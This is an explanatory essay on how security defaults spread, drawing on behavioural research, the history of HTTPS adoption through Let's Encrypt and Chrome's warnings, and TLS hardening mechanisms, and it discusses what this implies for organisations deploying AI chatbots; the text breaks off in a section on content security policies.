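# How Security Defaults Spread and What That Implies for AI Deployers

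## What a default setting is and who sets it for AI deployers

A default setting is the one a product or service uses when nobody chooses another. A new router comes with a preset password, a phone locks after a certain number of seconds, and a web server either encrypts its connections or leaves them readable. The owner can change these settings, but someone else chose them first, and many owners never change them. Security engineers have therefore long treated defaults as a form of protection. The best-known success is web encryption, which was optional for about two decades and then became nearly universal within a few years, mostly because browser makers, hosting companies and free tools turned it on by default.

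Organisations that use artificial intelligence are now in a comparable position. Most build on a model trained by another company, the model developer, which offers it as a download or through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model running elsewhere. An AI deployer is an organisation that puts a product or internal system built this way into use. Intermediaries such as cloud platforms, software vendors and protocols sit between the developer and the deployer. Each of them supplies settings, some of which are safeguards, meaning measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter on the model's output.

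Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password at login, shows how a default differs from other ways of promoting a safeguard. The feature is an option if it stays off until a user finds it in a menu and turns it on. It is a recommendation if the service also emails users advising them to turn it on, but the accounts of those who ignore the email stay as weak as before. It is a default if the service turns it on at registration and lets users opt out. It is a mandate if users cannot opt out, so an account does not work without a second factor. The boundary between default and mandate is not sharp, since a service can make opting out so laborious that few people manage it.

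### Fail-safe defaults

The standard origin of the idea in computer security is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It lists eight design principles, including fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A system that follows this principle keeps a list of who may enter and refuses everyone else. This makes mistakes less harmful and easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to add a legitimate user, that user complains and the administrator fixes the error. If the list instead names the people to keep out, a forgotten entry lets an intruder in, and quite possibly nobody notices.

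The principle has since widened well beyond access. In *SoK*, Ruohonen (2024) reviewed 148 peer-reviewed papers on safe and secure defaults. The earliest dated from the late 1990s, and publication accelerated markedly from the mid-2010s, when manufacturers were connecting cameras, routers and household devices to the internet with weak passwords or none. Engineers in this literature want functions that an attacker could exploit, such as open network ports, to start switched off, and protective features to start switched on. They have also added fallback rules for failures, such as having a drone open a parachute when it detects one.

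But a system cannot always refuse everything that nobody has approved. Browsers invert the 1975 principle by blocking known dangerous websites from a list. They do this because there are billions of legitimate sites and, as Ruohonen notes, no one could curate a list of them. A chatbot that takes questions in ordinary language has much the same problem, since its maker can list the databases it may open but not every acceptable question.

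The review also describes problems with secure defaults in practice. Hospital staff sometimes have to bypass access controls to save a patient. Software developers write workarounds when they find a simplified tool too restrictive, and in one reviewed paper they introduced vulnerabilities by disabling the protections. According to another, it may not be possible to design a secure default that anticipates every later use.

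### Why people keep defaults, and how often

People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they read it as advice from someone who knows the product better, or because they don't notice that they have a choice. All three explanations are plausible, but Ruohonen warns that most claims about behaviour in the security literature lack systematic evidence. One study in his sample found that 83.2% of students had never changed their passwords, while another found that owners of wireless networks often changed the default configuration.

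Behavioural science has better measurements of how defaults affect choices. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The effect was significantly positive in 46 datasets, not significant in ten and significantly negative in two. Sampling error explained only about 2% of the variation between datasets, so nearly all of it reflects real differences between defaults, and the 27-point average is a poor forecast for any particular case.

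Part of the difference seems to come from what people think the default means. Defaults had larger effects where the design suggested a recommendation or presented the default as the status quo. Ease of opting out made no measurable difference, but the experiments hardly varied it. Governments do vary it. Chile, for example, went from letting people decline organ donation by ticking a box to requiring a notarised statement. *The Limits of Defaults*, which reports four experiments and a meta-analysis, provides some direct evidence that inattention also plays a part. Defaults had an advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer.

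The size of the average effect is open to dispute. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a larger collection of experiments on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, including defaults, the estimated effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12 after correction for unpublished null results, with a credible interval from 0.00 to 0.43. But that group also includes other techniques, and Jachimowicz and colleagues had found signs in their own data that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. The evidence seems to support saying that defaults often work, but not promising an effect of a particular size.

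### Do organisations behave the same way?

Nearly all of these experiments concern individuals, but a deployer is an organisation, with budgets and perhaps a committee. The best evidence on firms comes from electricity. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2017), in *Heterogeneity in the effects of green energy defaults*, followed 7,889 business customers of a Swiss supplier that moved everyone to renewable power in 2016 unless they objected. The share of these firms on the renewable tariff rose from 0.5% in 2015 to 82.7% a year later. Large consumers, who had the most money at stake, accepted the default about as often as small ones. The effect also lasts. At another Swiss supplier, 71% of small and medium-sized firms were still on the green tariff in the sixth year, according to the University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change*.

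These figures are striking, but those from the 2017 study should be read with some caution because of the prices involved. In the same year, the supplier cut the renewable premium for businesses from 0.03 to 0.01 francs per kilowatt-hour, and the new renewable rate equalled the old conventional one. A firm that did nothing therefore paid, on average, the same rate as before, and its machines ran as they had. A chatbot safeguard may be just as unobtrusive, or it may regularly turn away paying customers. The Swiss result applies much better to unobtrusive safeguards than to ones that turn customers away, and better to a small business than to a bank whose security team reviews each setting.

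### Why deployers underinvest when left to choose

Inertia explains why a deployer leaves a setting alone, but a firm that does think about security may still decide against paying for it. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore argued that systems are particularly prone to fail when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers from the failure. American banks were generally liable for card fraud, while British banks could usually blame the customer. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously grew careless. Similarly, home computer users might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their hard disk, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack Microsoft.

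Economists call such a side effect on other people an externality. A shop whose chatbot leaks customers' addresses loses some goodwill, but the customers bear most of the remaining harm. The market does not reliably correct this, because buyers cannot easily tell secure software from insecure software and so have no reason to pay extra for security. A vendor trying to win a market also has a reason to postpone security, since strict controls make it harder for other companies to make their products work with the vendor's.

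Some safeguards face a further obstacle, which is that they pay off only once others have adopted them. Signed email is an example. A recipient who gets an unsigned message cannot tell a forgery from an honest message by someone who has not started signing. Accepting unsigned mail gives up most of the protection, and rejecting it cuts off everybody who has not adopted. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, describe the problem with a simple model. Let c be the cost of adopting, x the share of users who have already adopted, and b(x) the benefit to one adopter, which grows with x. A user adopts only when b(x) > c. In one version,

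b(x) = ln(1 + (e^M − 1)x),

where M is the benefit once everyone has adopted. If M is 3 and c is 1, the benefit overtakes the cost when about 9% of users have adopted. If c is 2, the threshold rises to about 33%. Below the threshold nobody has a reason to go first, although all would gain if all moved together.

An intermediary that switches the measure on for its customers can change both sides of the inequality at once, because it cuts each customer's cost to almost nothing and raises x. A protocol can also spread without an intermediary if it is useful to a single adopter. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines securely, spread one firm at a time because each firm benefited from using it internally, whatever other firms did.

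Both obstacles exist in AI, but they affect different safeguards. A filter on a chatbot's answers works immediately, even for the first firm to install it, so adoption depends only on whether that firm cares enough about harm to others. Checking the identity of an outside tool before an AI agent connects to it is closer to signed email, because toolmakers must first publish something to check. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) finds such network effects in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used standard for connecting AI agents to tools. It also notes that MCP leaves responsibility for many safeguards to downstream developers and end users.

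### One chatbot and the parties behind it

A furniture shop with twelve employees might want a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries, look up orders and issue refunds. The shop is part of the long tail, the many small deployers that each have little traffic and no security staff. The roles below describe a typical arrangement, though products differ and one company may fill several roles.

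| Party | What it contributes | Settings it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model and runs the API | Which requests the model refuses; which checks run on every request |
| Cloud platform | Sells access to the model along with computing services | Content filters, access keys, spending limits, activity logs |
| Maker of a framework or protocol | Supplies the code that links the model to other software | Whether an action needs confirmation; which tools may connect |
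| Chatbot vendor | Assembles the finished product | Standing instructions to the model; when a human takes over |
| Website platform | Hosts the shop and the vendor's plug-in | Which plug-ins it lists; which customer records they can read |
| The shop, as deployer | Installs the chatbot and answers to customers | Refund limits, the bot's name, any opt-outs left open to it |
| Customer | Asks the questions | Little beyond what to type and whether to ask for a person |

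Suppose the framework lets the model call a payment tool to issue refunds without human confirmation unless a programmer adds that step. The vendor's programmers are in a hurry and don't add it, and the shop's owner never sees a screen that mentions it. The chatbot can now pay refunds unsupervised, although nobody decided that it should. Bucknall and colleagues describe a real case of inherited weakness in MCP's official development kits, which pass a launch command to the operating system without checking it. Every server built on those kits inherited the behaviour.

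A party near the top of the table can change a setting for many shops at once but knows little about any one of them. The shop's owner knows what a reasonable refund on a sofa is, which the model developer doesn't, but the owner is also the person least likely to open the settings page. If the vendor uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer has no part in running the service and can't change the settings of copies already downloaded.

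### When a deployer is legally a provider

In the European Union, "deployer" is also a legal term, with a narrower meaning. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, gives different duties to different roles. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service "under its own name or trademark", whether or not it charges. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Bundesnetzagentur's wording predates the amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

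According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then releases it under their own name. If the furniture shop subscribes to a chatbot that a vendor built and sells under the vendor's brand, the vendor is the provider and the shop is a deployer. If the shop instead hires a freelancer to connect its website to a model developer's API and gives the resulting chatbot the shop's own name, the shop is both the provider and the deployer of the chatbot. It has had an AI system developed and has put it into service under its own name, since the Act counts first supply for one's own use as putting into service. The company behind the API is still the provider of the underlying model.

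A common arrangement falls between these and is harder to classify. The shop puts its own name and logo on a vendor's ready-made bot, but it is arguable whether uploading a returns policy and choosing a colour amounts to having a system developed. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) advises that an organisation must assess its role separately for each system or model and document the result, so the shop might be the provider of its chatbot but only the deployer of a recruitment tool it bought. The customer using the chatbot has no such role. RTR, the Austrian regulator, lists six kinds of actor under the Act, and neither users nor the people a system affects are among them.

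## How encrypted web connections became the default

Netscape, which made one of the first popular browsers, introduced web encryption in the mid-1990s to protect card payments and logins. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued a specification for it in May 2000. Fifteen years later, most pages still crossed the internet as readable text. By about 2020, nearly every page opened in Google's Chrome browser arrived encrypted. In October 2026, Google made Chrome ask for permission before opening a public site without encryption.

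### What HTTPS and certificates do

Browsers and websites exchange pages through a protocol called HTTP. Plain HTTP sends everything as readable text, so whoever controls equipment along the route, such as a café's Wi-Fi or an internet provider's network, can read or change the traffic. HTTPS sends the same messages through an encrypted channel set up by another protocol, Transport Layer Security (TLS). *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) explains that outsiders then cannot read or alter the content, and that the browser can check that it has reached the right site. Outsiders can still see the site's name and the size of the messages, and HTTPS does not protect against attacks on the website itself.

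Browsers check a site's identity using its certificate, a small signed file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key the site holds. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of accepted authorities, and the browser shows a warning if a site's certificate comes from anyone else or has expired. Some authorities also sell certificates with stricter checks, for instance of a company's registration papers, but browsers treat these the same as other certificates at a technical level. None of these checks establishes that a site is honest, so a fraudster can get a valid certificate for any domain he controls.

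### Why so few sites used it

Certificates used to be expensive. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in mid-2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain, and $766 for one that also covered its subdomains. One company, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged for cancelling them. That became a problem in 2014, when a software flaw known as Heartbleed forced many sites to cancel their certificates at once.

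The work of setting up HTTPS probably put off as many people as the price of a certificate. An administrator had to choose among confusing offers, generate a key, write a signing request, prove control of the domain, wait (sometimes for days) and then configure the server. In usability studies, administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate they already had. They had to repeat the procedure every year or so. A 2013 study that Aas and colleagues cite found only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers correctly configured, and about 13% configured so badly that some visitors could not open the site. Owners let about a fifth of trusted certificates lapse before renewing them. Customers saw a warning when a certificate had expired, while a site on plain HTTP opened normally, so adopting HTTPS added a risk of losing business.

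Many small sites rented space from shared hosting companies, which often offered no way to turn on HTTPS or expected customers to upload their own certificates. Site owners also saw little reason to insist on it. Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025) lists doubts about the need for HTTPS, along with cost and complexity, as features of the years before 2015. The doubts made some commercial sense, since interception mostly harmed visitors rather than site owners.

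### The pushes, 2010 to 2016

A few very large sites switched first. Google made HTTPS the default for Gmail in January 2010 and Twitter followed in February 2012, while *The New York Times* did not switch until January 2017. Felt and colleagues attribute such moves to public revelations of tampering and surveillance. That explanation fits the later moves better than the early ones, because the incidents they cite date from 2014 and 2015. In one, the American carrier Verizon was inserting tracking codes into its mobile customers' traffic. In another, researchers described a Chinese system, the "Great Cannon", that injected malicious code into web pages in transit.

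In August 2014 Google began to favour HTTPS sites in its search rankings, though only as "a very lightweight signal". Browser makers also started to reserve new functions for encrypted pages. From April 2016, for example, Chrome no longer let pages on plain HTTP request the user's location. The US government also ordered its agencies to use HTTPS.

None of this made certificates cheaper or easier to install. Two groups had been working on both problems separately since 2012, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and the other at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They joined forces in May 2013 and founded a nonprofit to run a free, fully automated certificate authority called Let's Encrypt. It opened to the public on 3 December 2015.

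A new certificate authority is useless until browsers accept its signature, which can take years because old phones and computers rarely receive new lists of accepted authorities. Let's Encrypt's founders considered buying an established authority's signing key for an estimated $1 million to $8 million. Instead, in October 2014, IdenTrust, an authority that most browsers already accepted, agreed to vouch for Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt's certificates worked in nearly every browser from the start, without visitors having to install or update anything.

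### How Let's Encrypt issues a certificate

Let's Encrypt works through a protocol that its founders designed and the IETF later standardised, the Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME). It lets a program on the web server deal directly with the authority's computers. For the furniture shop in the previous section, the exchange would go like this:

1. The program on the shop's server creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with Let's Encrypt. This serves as the shop's account.
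2. The program orders a certificate and lists the domain names it should cover.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code and a choice of tests for proving control of each name.
4. The program usually picks the simplest test. It saves the code in a file at an agreed address on the shop's website and reports that the file is ready.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the code matches, it accepts that the program controls the site.
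6. The program sends a signing request with the key that the certificate should carry, and Let's Encrypt returns the signed certificate.

ACME has no separate procedure for renewal, so the program orders another certificate. Let's Encrypt certificates last 90 days, while other authorities had offered a year or more. That is long enough for an owner to manage by hand in an emergency, but few people would want to do it four times a year, so the limit encourages them to automate. The authority's staff cannot issue certificates by hand, which keeps costs down and removes a common source of mistakes. The nonprofit spent about $3 million in 2018 and had 13 full-time employees in May 2019.

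Automation has had its own flaws. In early 2018 the security researcher Franz Rosén found that one of the original tests could let a customer of a shared hosting company obtain certificates for other customers' domains. Let's Encrypt disabled that test immediately and later replaced it. An attacker who can redirect internet traffic between the authority and a website may still pass the remaining tests, and the founders concede there may be no easy solution.

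The service still grew quickly. It issued its millionth certificate in March 2016, and two and a half years later it was issuing a million a day, according to anniversary figures quoted in *10 Years of Let's Encrypt* (Willison, 2025). By January 2019 it had more certificates in force than all other authorities combined. Its executive director, Josh Aas, wrote in *A Note from our Executive Director* (2025) that it serves more than 700 million websites.

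### Chrome's "Not secure" labels

For most of the web's history, browsers marked encrypted pages with a padlock or a similar sign and left unencrypted ones unmarked. Chrome reversed this in stages. In early 2017, it and Firefox began to warn users when an unencrypted (HTTP) page had a field for a password or card number. In October 2017, Chrome extended the label "Not secure" to every HTTP page where a visitor could type something, and to all HTTP pages in its private browsing mode. In 2018, it put the label on all HTTP pages. EFF welcomed the change and pointed out that certificates were by then easier and cheaper to get than ever.

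The delay frustrated people inside Google too. In *Inside "MOAR TLS"*, a talk about the company's campaign for HTTPS, Emily Schechter (2017) asked why the label had taken years. This was partly because people learn to ignore warnings they see all the time. Felt and colleagues mention this danger and advise browser makers to check how often each group of users would see a new warning before introducing it. In 2015, more than half of page loads were still unencrypted, so a warning on every unencrypted page would have taught users very little.

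### How fast encryption spread

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for about 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, after which the share hardly changed. Firefox data show the same pattern at a lower level. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for under 30% of page loads in 2014, that its share doubled between 2016 and 2019, and that it was a little above 80% at the end of 2024.

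Some of the gap between the browsers comes from measurement. Kerschbaumer and colleagues at Mozilla say the old Firefox counter underreports HTTPS. A new counter they installed in early 2025 showed about 92% of page loads using HTTPS. Josh Aas's letter makes the rise in HTTPS look larger than it was, because it compares a worldwide figure of 39% of page loads at the start with over 95% today "in many parts of the world".

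The share of page loads that use HTTPS can also differ greatly from the share of websites that do. A handful of popular sites account for much of what people open, so more than half of page loads can use HTTPS before most site owners have adopted it. Felt and colleagues measured both shares in February 2017, counting a site as using HTTPS by default if it redirected plain HTTP visitors to HTTPS.

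| What they counted, February 2017 | Share using HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Page loads in Chrome on Windows, United States | 63% |
| Page loads in Chrome on Windows, Japan | 36% |
| 100 popular sites not owned by Google, HTTPS by default | 44% |
| Top million sites, HTTPS available | 40% |
| Top million sites, HTTPS by default | 10% |
| All servers that answered a scan of the internet, HTTPS available | 10% |

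At that time, Windows users in the United States loaded most pages over encrypted connections, but nine in ten of the million most visited sites did not use encryption by default. Less popular sites were also less likely to offer it at all. Encryption was available on 87% of the top hundred sites, 51% of the top hundred thousand, and 40% of the full million.

Even the share of page loads that use HTTPS depends on browsing habits. Suppose someone searches on Google, which uses HTTPS, and reads nine results on unencrypted sites. If she opens each result in a new tab, 10% of her page loads use HTTPS. If she returns to the search page with the "Back" button after each result, the share is about 50%, even though she visited the same sites.

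Felt and colleagues expected the top sites to be almost entirely on HTTPS within a year and a half. They thought widespread adoption among less popular sites would take five more years unless some tool, hosting service or campaign brought a breakthrough.

### What the timing shows about causes

The share of page loads using HTTPS began to rise before most of the pushes could have had much effect. A study that Felt and colleagues cite found that the number of top-million sites with certificates grew 23% over 2012 and 2013. In Firefox, the share of page loads on HTTPS climbed from under 30% in 2014 to 39% at the start of 2016, when Let's Encrypt had been open to the public for only four weeks. No page yet carried a "Not secure" label in November 2016, by which time more than half of the pages people loaded in desktop Chrome used HTTPS (Chromium Blog, *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!*, 2016).

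By May 2017, HTTPS accounted for over three quarters of page loads on Windows, according to Justia (2017), a legal-information company whose blogger attended a Google talk on the subject. That figure probably includes moves within a page, which added about 20 points in Felt and colleagues' desktop data. Chrome didn't label all HTTP pages until about a year later, in 2018, too late to explain most of the increase. The prospect of that label may have had some effect earlier, since Google had announced the first labels in September 2016 and site owners could guess that more would follow.

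Let's Encrypt also cannot directly explain much of that climb. Its certificates secured only 3.6% of new encrypted connections among users of Firefox's test version in 2019, though it had issued most of the certificates in force. Connections are not quite the same as page loads, and test users are not typical, but the share is too small for either difference to matter much. More than 83% of the hundred biggest sites got their certificates elsewhere, using kinds with stricter identity checks that Let's Encrypt does not issue.

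Much of the rise in page loads must therefore have come from large sites that could already afford certificates. Felt and colleagues credit public demand and new browser features that worked only on encrypted pages. For smaller sites, they credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms that had begun to support HTTPS. These are informed but untested opinions from people with a stake in the matter. The authors worked at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, and one of them, Richard Barnes, had helped build Let's Encrypt.

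Better evidence on sites comes from Aas and colleagues, who followed about 141,000 that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019.

| Date | Sites without HTTPS | Share of the sample | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2015 | 62,142 | 44% | none |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 40% | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 34% | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 21% | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 14% | 30,229 |

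The number of sites without HTTPS fell fastest in 2017. It fell by 14% between January 2016 and February 2017, by 38% over the next eleven months, and by another 32% in 2018. The acceleration fits the first "Not secure" labels, which applied to any site with a login form from early 2017. It fits the growth of Let's Encrypt equally well, since the number of sites in the sample using it more than doubled in the same months. Hosting companies were also turning HTTPS on for all their customers. Because these changes overlapped and left no unaffected group of sites for comparison, their timing doesn't show which of them caused the acceleration.

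These figures do limit how much of this group's move to HTTPS Let's Encrypt can explain. The number of sites without HTTPS fell by 41,780, while Let's Encrypt gained 30,229 sites, so at least 11,500 must have gone to another authority. The number is probably much higher, because 75% of the long-established popular sites that used Let's Encrypt in 2019 had previously used a competitor. But sites that stay in the top million for over three years are not typical. Aas and colleagues found that, across the whole web, most sites that adopted Let's Encrypt were new to HTTPS. Let's Encrypt seems to have contributed most among small sites, where price and effort had been the main obstacles and where changes have little effect on page-load statistics.

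There is little evidence of how much Google's decision to rank HTTPS sites higher in search results helped. Kerschbaumer and colleagues write only that it "presumably" did. In April 2016, twenty months after Google introduced the ranking advantage, just 5% of the top million sites used HTTPS by default, so it can't have had much effect on the typical site by itself. It may have mattered more once certificates were free, when even a slight advantage in search results was worth the remaining effort.

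Credit for the spread of encryption is hard to divide because each push made later ones more effective, or at least easier to defend. It would have been harsh to label every small site "Not secure" when its owner had to pay $178 a year to remove the label. Free certificates removed that objection, and the labels gave owners who had never thought about encryption a reason to get one. As more sites switched, warnings became rarer, which allowed browser makers to strengthen them. Estimating what Let's Encrypt or the browsers would have achieved alone would require data that nobody collected at the time.

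The same pushes also worked much faster in some countries than in others. In February 2017, the typical Firefox user loaded 67% of pages over HTTPS in the United States but only 37% in Japan and 33% in South Korea. Felt and colleagues could not explain the difference and suggested investigating culture, old equipment and the law. By early 2025, Japan had reached 93.8% and South Korea 91.2%, compared with 96.4% in the United States. The two studies' methods differ somewhat, but the gap clearly narrowed a great deal.

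### Why the last few per cent remained

After 2020, the earlier pushes could not reach most of the traffic still on plain HTTP. The largest part goes to private addresses, such as those of a home router's settings page or a company's internal site. A certificate authority cannot vouch for an address like 192.168.0.1, because millions of devices on separate networks use it and nobody owns it. In Mozilla's 2025 data, 5.5% of page loads went to such local addresses and only 2.4% to ordinary sites over plain HTTP. Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chrome. Leaving out private sites raised the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux, which many software developers use, and from 95% to 98% on Windows.

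Neglect explains some of the rest. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic and found that many had not given switching any attention, though it was not especially hard for them. Many used HTTP only briefly, to redirect visitors to an encrypted page. Visitors saw no label because the address bar had already changed to the secure address, but an attacker could still have hijacked the initial HTTP connection.

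Poorer countries also lag in HTTPS use. In early 2025, HTTPS accounted for 51.2% of page loads in Sudan and 55.2% in Myanmar, compared with 98% in Denmark. Kerschbaumer and colleagues suggest that the worldwide average flattened partly because more people in less developed countries were coming online.

Whatever the cause, even a small share of unencrypted connections is a problem, because an attacker needs only one unencrypted page load to send a visitor somewhere dangerous. Thompson and colleagues concluded from the plateau that the risk would persist indefinitely if Google did nothing.

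### Chrome's default of October 2026

Google already had a stronger measure, a Chrome setting called "Always Use Secure Connections" that it had added in 2022. When the setting is on, Chrome tries HTTPS first for every site and, if that fails, shows a warning before it connects. The user can then go back or continue. The older label appeared only after the connection had begun, and *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) points out that the data was already exposed by then. But the new setting was off unless a user turned it on.

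Firefox's similar option, HTTPS-Only Mode, shows how little an optional setting can achieve. Only about two million people ever turned it on, and about a third of them later turned it off. For comparison, Mozilla's 2025 study drew on data from more than 140 million users.

Before changing Chrome's default, Google reduced the number of warnings about unencrypted sites. In 2024 it introduced a version of the warnings that leaves out private sites. Chrome also does not repeat a warning about a site that the user visits regularly. In 2025 Google turned this version on for a small percentage of Chrome 141 users to see how often it would interrupt them. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three.

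On 28 October 2025 Google announced that the setting would become the default in a year, which gave site owners time to prepare. Google scheduled the next step for April 2026, when it would turn the setting on for the more than one billion people who had opted in to Enhanced Safe Browsing, a stricter security mode in Chrome. On 21 October 2026 Google announced that it had extended the setting to everyone, on computers and phones.

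The warning is a default that users can override. A user who continues to an unencrypted site will not see the warning there again unless two weeks pass without a visit. Anyone can turn the feature off in Chrome's security settings, though Oberoi (2026) writes in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* that there is "no good reason" to do so. Users who had already chosen a setting keep it, according to the guide by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

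Early figures suggest that few people will have reason to look for the switch. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Google data showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. Warnings are even rarer on phones. These results look slightly better than the experiment's, as Google had predicted they would once more sites adopted encryption, but the published figures are too coarse to confirm an improvement.

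Google says that Chrome is the first browser to do this by default for all users. Mozilla had made a different choice for Firefox, reasoning that people care slightly more about uninterrupted browsing than about security. Firefox's HTTPS-First Mode, which Mozilla was preparing to roll out generally in early 2025, also tries the encrypted connection first, but if that fails, as it does in about 14% of attempted upgrades, it returns to plain HTTP without asking. This avoids interrupting users, but it also puts no pressure on site owners to switch to HTTPS.

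## Choosing a safeguard that can work as a default

HTTPS is an unusual success. Engineers have published many other free protections for the web and its underlying networks, but most remain rare or weak. Comparing the measures that spread with those that didn't suggests what to look for in a safeguard before trying to switch it on for thousands of organisations.

### What spread after the DigiNotar break-in

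In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued forged certificates. Browser makers stopped accepting the company's certificates, and over the next few years engineers designed several ways to make HTTPS harder to subvert. Amann, Gasser and colleagues (2017) measured how many sites had adopted them in *Mission Accomplished?*. Scanning from Munich and Sydney in April 2017, they covered 193 million domain names, about 58% of all those registered. Between 55 and 58 million completed an encrypted connection.

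They also graded each mechanism on effort and outage risk. Effort was "none" if a server's administrator had to do nothing, "low" if copying a line from a tutorial was enough, "medium" if the line needed simple changes, and "high" if the job took several steps or careful thought. Outage risk depended on how easily a mistake could make a site unreachable, how many users it would affect and how long the repair would take. Two of the mechanisms rely on the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into internet addresses.

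| Mechanism and year of standard | What it does | Effort | Outage risk | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCSV, 2015 | Stops an attacker from forcing a connection down to an older, weaker version of TLS | None | Low | 49.2 million |
| Certificate Transparency, 2013, with proof inside the certificate | Records certificates in public logs, where a domain's owner can spot a forged one | None | None | 7.0 million |
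| HSTS, 2012 | Makes a returning browser use only HTTPS for the site | Low | Low | 0.9 million |
| Certificate Transparency, with proof sent separately by the server | As above | High | None | 27,759 |
| HPKP, 2015 | Makes browsers reject a site's certificate unless it matches keys the owner has listed | High | High | 6,616 |
| CAA, 2013 | Lists in DNS which authorities may issue certificates for a domain | Medium | Low | 3,057 |
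| TLSA, 2012 | Publishes in DNS which certificate or key a site uses | High | Medium | 973 |

SCSV was among the newest of these mechanisms, yet more than 96% of the domains that answered over HTTPS used it correctly. Its code came with the standard encryption libraries, so administrators got it by installing updates, and many had probably never heard of it.

The two rows for Certificate Transparency make the best comparison because the protection, its age and its promoters are the same in both. When the certificate authority put the proof inside the certificate, the site's administrator had nothing to do, and 7.0 million domains had it. When the administrator had to configure the server to send the proof, about 250 times fewer domains had it. But low effort alone is not enough for wide adoption. A third method, which delivered the proof in the message confirming that a certificate is still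 valid, was graded "low" for effort but reached only 191 domains. It works only if the certificate authority supports it.

CAA is another exception to the pattern. It was easier and safer to deploy than HPKP, but fewer than half as many domains used it. One likely reason is that certificate authorities did not have to check CAA records until September 2017, five months after the scan, so early adopters gained little.

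This evidence is a correlation across a handful of mechanisms, and Amann and colleagues assigned the grades themselves. They point out that the counts fit several explanations. Administrators may have decided against a mechanism after weighing its effort and risk, not cared enough to look into it, or never heard of it. Certificate Transparency's success may be due as much to Google as to ease of use, since Google pushed it hard and controlled a popular browser and many large websites. The counts also need careful reading, because nearly a third of the HSTS domains apparently belonged to one hosting company, Network Solutions, which had switched the feature on without giving those domains valid certificates.

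### Why browsers withdrew key pinning

HPKP, or key pinning, addressed the DigiNotar problem directly. A site's owner listed the cryptographic keys that browsers should accept for the site, and visitors' browsers stored the list. They would then reject a forged certificate from a compromised authority. But they would also reject the real site if its owner lost the listed keys or moved to an authority whose keys were not listed, and the owner could not correct the lists already stored in visitors' browsers.

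In October 2017 Chrome's engineers proposed removing pinning. In *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, Palmer (2017) wrote that it was hard to build a list of pins certain to work, because browsers and operating systems accept different certificate authorities and the authorities change their own arrangements. He also feared that an attacker with one forged certificate could set false pins and lock visitors out of a site that had never used pinning, though he knew of no case. Removal would affect very few sites, since a scan by the security researcher Scott Helme had found only 375 of the top million using pinning in August 2016.

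Some readers of the proposal objected that two years was too short a trial for something that might take ten or fifteen to catch on. Phillip Hallam-Baker, who co-wrote the CAA standard, was sorry but not surprised to see pinning fail. He replied that, for most sites, losing the ability to publish at all is a much bigger worry than losing confidentiality. His explanation seems better, since more time would not have made a mistake less damaging. In November 2019, Mozilla announced the removal of pinning from Firefox in Keeler's *intent to unship*. In June 2026, 654 popular sites were still sending pinning instructions, according to Helme's *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*.

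### Content security policies that protect little

A content security policy limits what a browser will load on a page. Its main purpose is to stop cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets their own script to run on someone else's site, for instance by hiding it in a comment. The site's owner lists the places that scripts may come from, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else.

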